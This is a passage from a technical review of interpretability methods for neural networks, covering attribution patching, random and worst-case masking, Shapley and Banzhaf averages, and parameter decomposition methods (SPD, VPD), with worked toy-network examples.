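Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, a gradient method designed to find faithful circuits. Its estimates for single heads were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. This supports the distinction between finding faithful circuits and estimating the effects of single heads.

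Replacement values matter as much here as in real ablations. When the benchmark's scores came from EAP with mean activations, GPT-2 small's result on IOI was 0.29 instead of 0.03, because the final test used activations from altered prompts. Improving the gradient calculation would not fix this, because the scores would still estimate the effect of a different ablation from the one tested.

### How stable the scores are

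A circuit based on these estimates can change when the researcher draws new prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) drew attention to this problem in EAP-IG, and later work has looked for the source of the variation.

One symptom is a connection whose score is positive on some prompts and negative on others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a public competition on the same benchmark that repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. Together with other changes to the selection step, this improved the score for IOI in Qwen-2.5 from 0.02 to 0.01 (lower is better). But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than EAP, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to judge which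 signs are stable.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its steps. The input moves in equal steps, but a component's activation may barely change in one step and change a lot in the next. EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight anyway. They use a quantity called conductance, which weights each slope by how far the activation moves in that step:

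$$\text{conductance} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\Big|_{k}\,\big(a_{k+1} - a_k\big).$$

A small example shows why this matters. As an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, let one component have activation $x^2$ and contribute the square of that activation to the output. Let another have activation $x$ and contribute 0.8 times it. The first contributes 1 in total and the second 0.8, so the first matters more. With many steps, EAP-IG's weighting gives the first component

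$$1 \times \int_0^1 2x^2\,dx = \tfrac23$$

and the second 0.8, which reverses their order. Conductance gives 1 and 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher proved that conductance always ranks components correctly when their contributions simply add, but their proof doesn't cover redundancy. In the toy networks the activations move evenly with the input, so conductance also gives 0.5 to every component.

To measure stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same source and compared the resulting circuits. They calculated the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Circuits based on conductance overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, and were about as faithful.

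Rewording the prompts caused variation that better estimates would not remove. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over both groups mixes different circuits, and a connection necessary for one kind of sentence may look only moderately important.

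They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. Faithfulness is measured relative to the full model's behaviour, so a reasonable circuit can look extremely bad on a prompt where the model shows almost no preference. This may explain some of the outliers of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues reported.

### Choosing the dose

By testing several signal strengths, researchers can find where a response begins as well as whether it exists. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, tested five, so they could distinguish a gradual response to a weakened neuron from a sudden one.

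Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines linear attribution with interventions of different strengths. It trains a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers using features that are usually inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, it holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another's input linear, so activation times slope gives the exact contribution.

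Ameisen and colleagues compare their linear model of a prompt to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. Fixing the attention weights avoids the problem of saturated attention by excluding every effect that comes from changing where a head attends. When a small model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" appeared to have minimal influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected the attention weights, which their method doesn't explain.

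*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) treats its attribution graphs as hypotheses and tests them by changing features in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected.

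To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its normal value ($m < 0$), which is a stronger intervention than ablation. If the response curve is a straight line, setting $m = -1$ has twice the effect of setting $m = 0$. When features are redundant, the two interventions can give opposite answers. In the either-suffices network, setting $a$ to −1 gives $\min(1,\ -1 + 1) = 0$, although removing $a$ has no effect. The negative value cancels $b$'s contribution, so the test shows that $a$ can control the output, but not that the output needs $a$.

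Because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, the effects on features before that layer must match the graph's predicted direct effects. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with features for other places. Substituting California made the model answer "Sacramento". Changing the answer took a larger dose when the new place wasn't a US state. They suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had activated. A single test at a high dose would have shown only that every substitution could change the answer.

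A similar pattern appeared when *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* changed a request for an antonym into one for a synonym. According to a blog review of the paper, this took about four times the features' normal activation, and the threshold was consistent across languages. That consistency is some evidence that the languages share the same features. But a feature at four times its normal strength may also act through pathways it doesn't ordinarily use, as Liu and Chen found when they amplified interventions by similar amounts in models with planted pathways.

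## Random masking and average effects

Single ablation, partial scaling and plain gradients measure a component's effect while the rest of the network is intact, so they miss a component that matters only when another one is ablated. Random masking also switches the other components on and off, so it samples the component's effect in many states of the network. Researchers usually report the average over those states.

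### Two ways to average

Let $v(S)$ be the output when we keep the components in $S$ and ablate all the others. Adding component $i$ to $S$ changes the output by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The two standard ways of averaging this change differ in how often they sample each $S$.

The Banzhaf value keeps or ablates each of the other components on the toss of a fair coin. With $n$ components in total,

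$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out $i$. It takes its name from John Banzhaf, a lawyer who used it in 1965 to measure voting power.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns together. For a network, all $n$ components start ablated and are restored one at a time. The Shapley value of component $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ is restored, averaged over all $n!$ orders. In every order, these changes add up to the difference in output between the intact and the fully ablated network. The Shapley values therefore add up to the same difference, although Banzhaf values generally don't.

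In the toy networks there are only two contexts for $a$, and both averages weight them equally:

| Effect of adding $a$ | Either-suffices | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|
| With $b$ missing | 1 | 0 |
| With $b$ present | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By symmetry $b$ also gets 0.5 in each network. As with integrated gradients on the joint path, averaging discards which context produced the effect.

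The tie depends on ablating each component half the time. If we instead ablate each component with probability $\alpha$, the average effect of $a$ is $\alpha$ in the either-suffices network and $1 - \alpha$ in the both-needed network. At $\alpha = 0.05$ these are 0.05 and 0.95, close to the 0 and 1 that single ablation gives. An average effect is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports how much of the network was ablated.

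### Interaction terms

The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured distinguishes the toy networks even at $\alpha = 0.5$. It is the effect of adding $a$ when $b$ is present minus the effect when $b$ is missing. This equals −1 in the either-suffices network and +1 in the both-needed network. Researchers often interpret a negative interaction as redundancy and a positive one as synergy, where the components together achieve something that neither achieves alone.

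With more than two components, the interaction between a pair can depend on the others, and averaging can again hide it. For example, suppose three components produce the output whenever at least two are active. The interaction between the first two is +1 when the third is missing, because both are needed, and −1 when the third is present, because either one is enough. These values average to 0, which is also the result for two components that don't interact.

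Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove a related result for a network that outputs whether an odd number of its three inputs are 1. The network does no better than chance unless all three inputs are present, so two inputs interact only when the third is present. Some standard pairwise scores average this interaction to a value with magnitude 1/4, while others give 0. The researchers conclude that one signed number per pair can't represent how the inputs interact.

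Their alternative is to record, for each component, the smallest gain in any context, the gain when every other component is missing, and the largest gain in any context. Redundancy is the gain alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone. For $a$, redundancy is 1 and synergy is 0 in the either-suffices network, while redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1 in the both-needed network.

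This profile can miss redundancy. In the network that requires two of three components, a component's gain is 0 alone, 1 with one other present and 0 with both, so the profile shows a synergy of 1 and no redundancy. Yet the intact network can lose any one of the three without changing its output. Aghilar and colleagues also define a version for pairs, which takes the largest positive and the largest negative interaction over all contexts and shows both synergy and redundancy in this network.

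Extremes take more computation to estimate than averages, because a few random contexts give a fair estimate of an average but may miss the context that produces the extreme. If the search skips some contexts, the smallest gain it finds may be higher than the true minimum. For ten heads in GPT-2 small's IOI task, the researchers could test every combination. The smallest gain for head 9.6, a name mover, was negative, so restoring it made the prediction worse in at least one context.

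### Ten components that can each do the job

Average effects capture less of the redundancy as the number of redundant components grows. Suppose ten components each have value 1 and the output is $y = \min(1,\ \text{sum})$, so any one of them is enough to produce the full output.

Under random orderings, a component changes the output only if it comes first, which happens one time in ten. Its Shapley value is 1/10. Under coin-flip masks, it changes the output only if the other nine are all missing, so its Banzhaf value is

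$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^9 = \tfrac{1}{512}.$$

Scaling the others by random factors between 0 and 1 is gentler still. If their factors add up to $s$, removing our component lowers the output by $1 - s$ when $s$ is below 1 and by nothing otherwise. For nine independent uniform factors, the density of $s$ between 0 and 1 is $s^8/8!$, so the average effect is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - s)\,\frac{s^8}{8!}\,ds = \frac{1}{10!} = \frac{1}{3{,}628{,}800}.$$

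All three numbers describe the same component in the same network. An experimenter who drew a thousand coin-flip masks would expect the component to matter in about two of them, and one who drew a thousand partial masks would almost certainly never see it matter.

A tiny average doesn't imply redundancy either. If the network instead computes $y = \max(0,\ \text{sum} - 9)$, removing any one of the ten components from the intact network reduces the output to 0. But the averages are again 1/10, 1/512 and 1/3,628,800, because in nearly every random context some other component is already missing and the output is 0 anyway. Only the Shapley value (1/10) is large enough to notice, because it gives nearly empty and nearly complete networks as much weight as half-empty ones.

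### Predicting the effect of random ablations

Researchers can't try every context in a large network, but they can fit a simple model to a random sample. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this component modelling. For one input, they ablate many random sets of components, record the output each time, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output based on which components were present. Each component's coefficient is its score.

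If masks switch components on and off independently, a component's best-fitting coefficient equals its average effect under those masks. Shah and colleagues always ablate a fixed share of the network, which is nearly equivalent to independent masking when there are thousands of components. Their scores are therefore defined much like the Banzhaf value, but with 5% or 10% of components ablated instead of half.

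They tested the method mainly on three image classifiers. The components were convolutional filters in the two ResNets and rows of weight matrices in the vision transformer, and ablating one meant setting its weights to zero. The output measure was the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They then ablated new random sets of the same size and compared the real outputs with the predictions. The table gives the average correlation:

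| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 2,306 | 22,720 | 82,944 |
| Share ablated in each run | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Random ablations used for fitting | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Regression on random ablations | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Adding up single-ablation effects | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Adding up gradient estimates | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

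Single ablation measures exactly how removing one filter affects the intact network, but this is only a weak guide to the filter's effect when many others are also missing. Each ResNet-50 test removed about 1,100 filters at once. The regression predicts the results better because it was fitted to networks with filters removed in the same way. When Shah and colleagues doubled the share of filters removed to 10%, its correlation fell to 0.48.

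A purely additive model works surprisingly well for a network full of nonlinear steps, but a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance must come from interactions, and some may come from estimation error, since 22,720 coefficients were estimated from 100,000 runs.

The researchers also used the scores to edit the ResNet-50 so that it would no longer recognise chain-link fences. They looked for filters that scored much higher on pictures of fences than on other pictures. Ablating eight of them cut accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same. The eight filters therefore matter jointly for recognising fences, but the search may have missed others. A filter with nine perfect substitutes, for example, would have scored practically zero, because with 5% of filters missing at random, all nine substitutes would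 be absent together only about twice in a trillion runs.

### Inferring masks from correct answers

In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) infer which on-off masks a network was probably running under, given that it performed well. They treat every mask as equally likely beforehand, then weight each one by how well the network performs with it. They call the result the ablation mask distribution. A component that is left on in nearly all the successful masks is probably one the task requires.

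Each mask's weight is the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its accuracy, so that a mask that scores 95% counts 19 times as much as one that scores 50%. With $p$ itself as the weight, it would count only about twice as much.

When the network succeeds at the task, the probability that a component is present is near 1 if the task requires it, near 0 if it interferes, and near 0.5 if it makes no difference. The component's importance score is 1 minus the entropy of its presence given success, and ranges from 0 to 1. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the component's presence is.

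Unlike the Banzhaf value, this score separates the toy networks. For simplicity, count a mask as successful only if the output is 1, and weight all successful masks equally:

| | Either-suffices | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful masks | $a$; $b$; $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ |
| Chance that $a$ is present, given success | 2/3 | 1 |
| Importance of $a$ | 0.08 | 1 |

Looking only at successes excludes the contexts in which losing $b$ had already broken the both-needed network, and those contexts had lowered its average effect to 0.5.

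A redundant component, however, gets a low score, which soon becomes too small to detect as the number of redundant components grows. If any one of ten components is enough, 1,023 of the 1,024 masks succeed, and a given component is present in 512 of those, so its importance score is less than one in a million.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. The network has 24 units that represent which kind of feature to report, such as an animal's category, and a mask sets some of them to zero. Many units with high activations had low importance, so high activation does not show that a unit is important.

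They also compared the entropy of whole masks with the sum of the entropies for single units. If units substitute for one another, a mask that lacks one is more likely to include another, so the whole-mask entropy should be lower than the sum. It was only 4.62% lower on average, and they infer that the units work mostly independently. The gap is 14% in the either-suffices network, but only 0.014% with ten interchangeable components. A small gap is therefore stronger evidence against tightly linked pairs than against large redundant groups.

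Nam and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of network on one dataset, and that the method is hard to scale. Even 24 units have nearly 17 million possible masks.

### Searching for a circuit with random masks

Random masks can also guide a search for circuits. Li and Janson used them to find the small IOI circuits on which they compared ablation methods. Their algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, gives every connection $k$ a number $\theta_k$ between 0 and 1, the current estimate of the probability that the connection belongs in the circuit. Each run draws a factor $\alpha_k$ for each connection, where 1 keeps it, 0 replaces it completely and anything between blends the two. With $w = \theta_k(1 - \theta_k)$, the rule is

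- $\alpha_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability $w$;
- $\alpha_k = 1$ with probability $\theta_k - w/2$;
- $\alpha_k = 0$ with probability $1 - \theta_k - w/2$.

The average factor is always $\theta_k$. At $\theta_k = 0.5$, a quarter of the draws are partial, and this share falls toward zero as the algorithm's estimate for a connection becomes more certain.

The algorithm learns $\theta_k$ from those partial draws by measuring the slope of the loss with respect to $\alpha_k$ and adjusting $\theta_k$ accordingly. A penalty also pushes every $\theta_k$ down to keep the circuit small. As on the response curve, the average slope over uniformly drawn factors equals the effect of full ablation, so the algorithm can estimate that effect without ablating each connection separately. The other connections are also masked at random during this estimate.

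Those random contexts change during the search. At first, the masks remove about half of each connection on average. Later, they concentrate on the candidate circuit, which is the context that matters for the final result.

On IOI, the random-mask search found a circuit of 385 connections with a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model under counterfactual ablation. ACDC, an older algorithm that tries removing connections one after another, needed about twice as many connections for a similar KL divergence. The random-mask search did better than the competing methods at every circuit size, on both tasks and under all four kinds of ablation. It can also learn the constants for optimal ablation during the search, which ACDC can't do because the best constants change with every candidate circuit.

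The search looks for a sufficient circuit, so it can leave out a component identical to one it keeps. Suppose the loss is the drop in output, and apply the same rule to $a$ and $b$ in the either-suffices network. Keeping $a$ reduces the loss by $1 - \theta_b$ on average. If $\theta_a$ is slightly higher than $\theta_b$, keeping $b$ reduces the loss by slightly less, so $\theta_b$ rises more slowly and the gap widens. The search ends with one component at 1 and the other at 0, and which is which depends on chance. Someone who read $\theta$ as causal importance would conclude that one of two identical components does everything.

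### Stochastic parameter decomposition

The methods described so far need a list of components to start with. Bushnaq and colleagues' stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) instead learns the components and their importance together, using random partial masks to constrain both.

First, SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, the subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

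Given an activation vector $x$, a subcomponent computes the number $V_c^{\top} x$ and outputs that multiple of $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for networks that pack many operations into few dimensions. A faithfulness loss trains the subcomponents to sum to the original weights by penalizing the mean squared difference between the sum and those weights.

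Second, a small trained network takes the number $V_c^{\top} x$ for each subcomponent and outputs a causal importance value $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. This value predicts how far one can ablate the subcomponent on this input without harm. At $g = 0$ any amount of ablation should be harmless, and at $g = 0.95$ one should be able to remove at most 5% of the subcomponent.

Third, SPD draws a mask for each subcomponent uniformly between $g_c$ and 1,

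$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathcal{U}(0, 1),$$

and runs the network with the weights $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^{\top}$. The reconstruction loss is the distance between this output and the original one, for example the KL divergence. A second version masks one layer at a time, because masking everything at once gives a noisy signal.

So far the easiest solution would be to set every $g$ to 1 and never ablate anything. The last ingredient, the minimality loss, charges for importance:

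$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p, \qquad p > 0.$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the subcomponents and the importance values together. Setting each mask to exactly $g_c$ could let the small networks that compute $g$ perform part of the computation themselves, by switching artificial subcomponents on and off as needed. Drawing the masks at random prevents this, because a subcomponent marked unimportant still returns at an unpredictable strength and must do no harm when it does.

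### What SPD finds in small models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The simplest network compresses five inputs, few of them active at once, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The correct decomposition has one subcomponent for each input. Given 20 subcomponents, SPD used five and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The five pointed in the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 1.000) and had nearly the right lengths (a ratio of 0.993), whereas SPD's predecessor made them about 10% too short.

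A harder network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each function uses many neurons and each neuron contributes to many functions. SPD split the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It also worked on versions that spread the neurons over two or three layers, although those results varied with the random starting point.

When the weight on the minimality loss was too low, several subcomponents counted as important for the same input. Too high a weight pushed importance values well below 1, and the outputs no longer matched the original network's. The researchers could recognise the right setting because they already knew what the correct result was.

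Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to text by letting the importance of a subcomponent at one token depend on the other tokens. They trained a two-layer transformer on a task that requires an induction head and decomposed it. SPD recovered the expected two steps, with a single subcomponent in every matrix except the one that carries the identity of the token to be copied. That matrix used 11 subcomponents for 128 possible tokens.

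The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its first layer distributed attention differently (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer). The difference may lie at positions that don't affect the answer, but a reconstruction loss computed only from the output can't show whether it does.

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. With so little data, the decomposition could build a new shortcut in weights that the two sentences don't use. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of layers in each run, so that no shortcut could rely on other layers also being replaced. The resulting decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing two directions in the first MLP layer, one read at "obe" and one at "Bryant", made "basketball"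 much less likely and had little effect on other facts.

Earlier work had edited such facts in later layers. Christensen and Smith zeroed out the whole layer where editing the fact worked best, found that the model could still produce it, and concluded that the fact is not stored there. But the experiment shows only that the model can produce the fact for this sentence without that layer, since another layer might supply it too.

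### What a causal importance value means

Braun and colleagues, whose later method uses the same values, say that at $g = 1$ it should be impossible to ablate the subcomponent without affecting the output. The either-suffices network is a good place to check this. Treat $a$ and $b$ as the contributions of one subcomponent each, on an input where both are 1. The masked output is $\min(1,\ m_a + m_b)$. Since each mask can fall as low as its importance value, the output is safe for every permitted mask exactly when

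$$g_a + g_b \ge 1.$$

Many pairs of values satisfy this, and the minimality loss chooses among them:

| $g_a$ and $g_b$ | Cost at $p = 2$ | Cost at $p = 1$ | Cost at $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |

When $p$ is above 1, the penalty is lowest when both subcomponents are rated half important. When $p$ is below 1, it is lowest when one is rated fully important and the other irrelevant, and nothing in the network determines which. At $p = 1$, every split has the same penalty. In this case, the training procedure determines the importance ratings, because the exponent is one of its settings.

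Researchers have used values of $p$ both above and below 1. Christensen and Smith lowered $p$ from 0.9 to 0.1 during training, which favours a single winner throughout. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) lowered it from 2 to 1 when they decomposed two transformers on short lines of Python, which favours an even split until $p$ reaches 1.

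Neither answer describes single necessity. With importance values of 1 and 0, one can still remove $a$ from the intact network and lose nothing. With 0.5 and 0.5, each subcomponent is supposed to tolerate only half of its own removal, but either can be removed completely if the other stays. Each importance value is part of a joint guarantee and sets how far its subcomponent may shrink when all the others may shrink to their own limits at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a network might repair the loss of an important subcomponent, in which case the output doesn't causally depend on it.

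The penalty has much less effect on the mask values in the both-needed network. Any reduction in either value lowers the output, so an exact reconstruction requires both to be 1, whatever $p$ is.

Random masks enforce the guarantee only loosely. In the either-suffices network, values of 0.4 and 0.4 break it, but the average squared error is just 0.0004, so even a weak penalty will push the values below the level at which the guarantee holds. With ten components of which any one suffices, SPD could mark all ten as completely unimportant, and the random masks would lower the output in only one draw out of 3,628,800. Removing all ten takes the output to 0, and a search for harmful masks would easily find this case.

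Random partial masks are also mild, since an unimportant subcomponent keeps half its strength on average. In Braun and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random masks, and to 2.99 when they set every mask to its lowest permitted value.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked directly for missing redundant mechanisms. Their method decomposes only the weights that process chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one undivided remainder. As a test case, they trained a tiny transformer to copy a number while randomly dropping one of its two attention layers. Each layer therefore learned to copy the number on its own, so the transformer is a trained version of the either-suffices network.

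They then ablated subcomponents one at a time, first in the full model and then in a model made only of the parts marked important. If a part not marked important can substitute for a subcomponent, ablating that subcomponent should do more damage in the second model. Many attention subcomponents behaved this way, so the decomposition had left out many of their substitutes, even though its training also used masks chosen to damage the model's performance.

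A decomposition of how a language model processes CSS, the code that styles web pages, showed preliminary signs of the same problem, but the one for the lines of Python did not. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this a coarse test. It detects only substitutes that compensate almost completely, and it can judge only a small fraction of subcomponents. The omission matters to anyone who wants to delete a fact from a model, because the copy that the decomposition left out would remain.

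### Does masking weights avoid choosing a baseline?

SPD doesn't require an explicit choice of replacement value for a subcomponent, but it still uses one implicitly. A subcomponent contributes $m_c U_c (V_c^{\top} x)$, which is zero when $m_c = 0$. SPD is therefore a form of zero ablation applied to learned subcomponents, at intermediate strengths as well as at full strength.

Zero ablation is easier to justify for an SPD piece than for a whole attention head. SPD is designed to find pieces that the network doesn't use on most inputs. If $V_c^{\top} x$ is close to 0 on those inputs, ablating the piece there changes almost nothing, and on the inputs where the network does use the piece, zero is at least close to its usual value.

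The argument fails for a piece that always writes the same constant, if later layers depend on that constant. SPD marks such a piece as important on every input, although optimal ablation would show no effect. If the network stored the constant in a bias, a number added regardless of the input, SPD would not test it, because Bushnaq and colleagues leave biases out of the decomposition.

How the network encodes a signal matters too. Suppose the either-suffices network stored $a' = 1 - a$ and $b' = 1 - b$ and computed

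$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ a' + b' - 1).$$

The network would give the same output on every input, but the importance would move to the opposite inputs. Where the behaviour occurs, both stored values would now be 0, so masking them would change nothing and both importance values would be 0. Where the behaviour doesn't occur, both importance values would be 1.

Attention gives a less artificial example. If every subcomponent in a head's query and key matrices has a mask of 0, all the attention scores are 0, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. The head then averages over all the positions it can attend to. Christensen and Smith point out that such a head is still in use, which is why they don't compare the size of their circuits with those from other methods. Shah and colleagues say more generally that setting a component's weights to zero doesn't remove it from the network, and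 that their scores predict the response to the particular shift that zeroing causes.

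## Worst-case masking

The average loss over random masks can stay low even if a few of them ruin the output. A mask that raises the loss by 5 but comes up once in 1,000 draws adds only 0.005 to the average. If a coin toss decides whether each component stays, a given set of 20 components is all missing in only about one draw in a million. Yet an engineer who wanted to delete a model's knowledge of biology would remove a set like that on purpose, and a low average loss would be a poor guide to the result.

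SPD trains on the average error over random masks, so it enforces its guarantee only loosely. Braun and colleagues point out that random masks would be enough if the error could reach exactly zero. In practice some error always remains, and it may be concentrated in a few masks. When they trained a decomposition on random masks alone, a deliberate search found masks that did more damage than random ones.

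Even the average loss under random masks can understate how much masking harms a model. Random masks raised the small language model's loss only slightly, to 2.84, but the model had already reached that loss after 27% of its training compute.

### How the search works

Their answer, published in May 2026, is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It keeps SPD's subcomponents, importance values and masks. SPD draws the number $r_c$ that sets each mask at random, from 0 for the lowest permitted mask to 1 for no ablation. VPD does this too, but it also looks for the values that do the most damage. If $f(x)$ is the intact network's output and $f_r(x)$ the masked network's, the search tries to reach

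$$\max_{r}\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_r(x)\big).$$

The program searches for the worst-case $r$ by gradient ascent. It starts from some choice of $r$, runs the masked network, and calculates the slope of the divergence with respect to every $r_c$. It then moves each $r_c$ a little in the direction that increases the divergence, resets any value outside the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. The search cannot ablate a subcomponent with an importance value of 1, because its mask is always 1.

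During training, the search takes three such steps for every step of the decomposition. The decomposition then adjusts to reduce the damage, either by raising an importance value or by changing the subcomponents so that removing them does less damage.

In the either-suffices network, the search can find a much larger error than random masks usually produce, but only if it starts where the output is below its cap. With importance values of 0.4 and 0.4, random masks give an average squared error of only 0.0004. The lowest permitted masks give an output of 0.8 and a squared error of 0.04, about 100 times as much. If the search starts at $r_a = r_b = 0.1$, both masks are 0.46, the output is 0.92, and following the slope leads to the worst case. If it starts at $r_a = r_b = 0.5$, the masks add up to 1.4 and the output is at its cap, so every slope is 0 and the search never moves. Only one random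 starting point in 18 has a nonzero slope.

Flat regions of the loss are an even bigger obstacle when any one of ten components is enough to preserve the network's behavior. Removing all ten exposes the failure, but gradient ascent from a random mask would almost never find that combination. The loss in real networks is rarely perfectly flat, though it is nearly so where attention saturates. The damage found by a gradient search is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

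VPD also changes how SPD handles any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. It treats this difference as an extra part whose importance is always 0. The search can remove or restore this part freely, which discourages training from leaving useful computation there. Another penalty discourages each subcomponent from being important on too many inputs, since a rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations. VPD still uses random masks in training because they keep it from stalling early on and from improving worst-case accuracy at the expense of average accuracy.

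### Why every combination has to work

VPD aims at a condition that covers every permitted mask:

$$f_r(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

For a given input, removing any combination of the unimportant parts, to any degree, should not change the output. This is much stricter than the usual circuit test, in which researchers remove all the unimportant parts at once and check that the output stays the same.

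Braun and colleagues defend the stricter condition with an argument about lookup tables. Suppose we invent a separate component for every training input, choose its weights so that it gives the right output on that input, and call it important only there. On each training input, we can then remove all the other components and still get the right output. But the components are only a table of memorised answers, which we could have built without looking inside the network.

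A network that computes $y = 3x$ can be decomposed by giving each of 1,000 inputs its own component with a weight of 3, plus a leftover weight of −2,997 so that the weights add up to the original 3. Each input's component gives the right answer alone, so this decomposition passes the test of removing everything else. It fails the any-combination condition, because restoring another input's component, which is unimportant on the current input, changes the output to $6x$. A single component with a weight of 3, important on every nonzero input, passes both tests.

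The condition also allows separate explanations to be combined. Suppose the components in $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. Any component in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is unimportant on $x_1$, so keeping it should not change the output on $x_1$. The two sets together should then give the right output on both inputs. Without this property, a researcher could explain the outputs on thousands of prompts separately and still be unable to describe the network as a whole.

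All of this supports testing combinations, but not by itself a worst-case search, since testing with random masks would rule out the table of 1,000 components just as clearly. The search is worth doing only when the harmful combinations are rare.

### A pronoun and a bracket

Braun and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, about 10,000 of which are ever noticeably important. An average of 205 matter at each token position.

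Some subcomponents span several attention heads. One query subcomponent in the second layer is important on 96.7% of tokens and has substantial weights in several heads. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents changed that attention very little. Ablating one head at a time would have removed only part of this function each time.

The circuit behind a single prediction was found by freezing the subcomponents and training new importance values on one prompt. The training rewarded a high probability for the correct token and penalized high importance values. In "The princess lost her crown", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The table shows the probability of "her" when different circuits are protected from masking and the rest of the network is masked in three ways.

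| Circuit | Rest removed as the importance values direct | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents, found without random or worst-case masks | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents, found with both | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to interpret. One route uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess", though random masks then reduce the probability of "her" to 0.275.

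The six-part circuit fails under worst-case masks. Its parts can produce "her", but they can't suppress the rest of the network when the search chooses masks that push it towards other words. A 14-part circuit found with random masks also failed, giving "her" a probability below 0.0005. A 160-part circuit for "The prince lost his crown" gave results similar to those of the larger princess circuit. It gave "his" a probability of 1.000, 0.998 and 0.383 under the three kinds of mask, compared with 0.512 in the intact model.

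The larger circuits are more robust partly because of their size. Adding a part to a circuit protects that part from masking and leaves the search fewer options, so the true worst case can't get worse. A comparison with other circuits of 150 parts would show how much the choice of parts contributes to robustness.

Braun and colleagues say that all 150 parts probably play some role, because training would otherwise have dropped them. But the search was attacking the circuit during training, so some parts may be needed only in states that the search created. They also consider it a warning sign that small circuits often outscore the model. Their 150-part circuit does too, at 1.000 against the model's 0.586. Training rewarded a high probability for "her", not a match with the model, so it did not penalize either circuit for scoring above 0.586.

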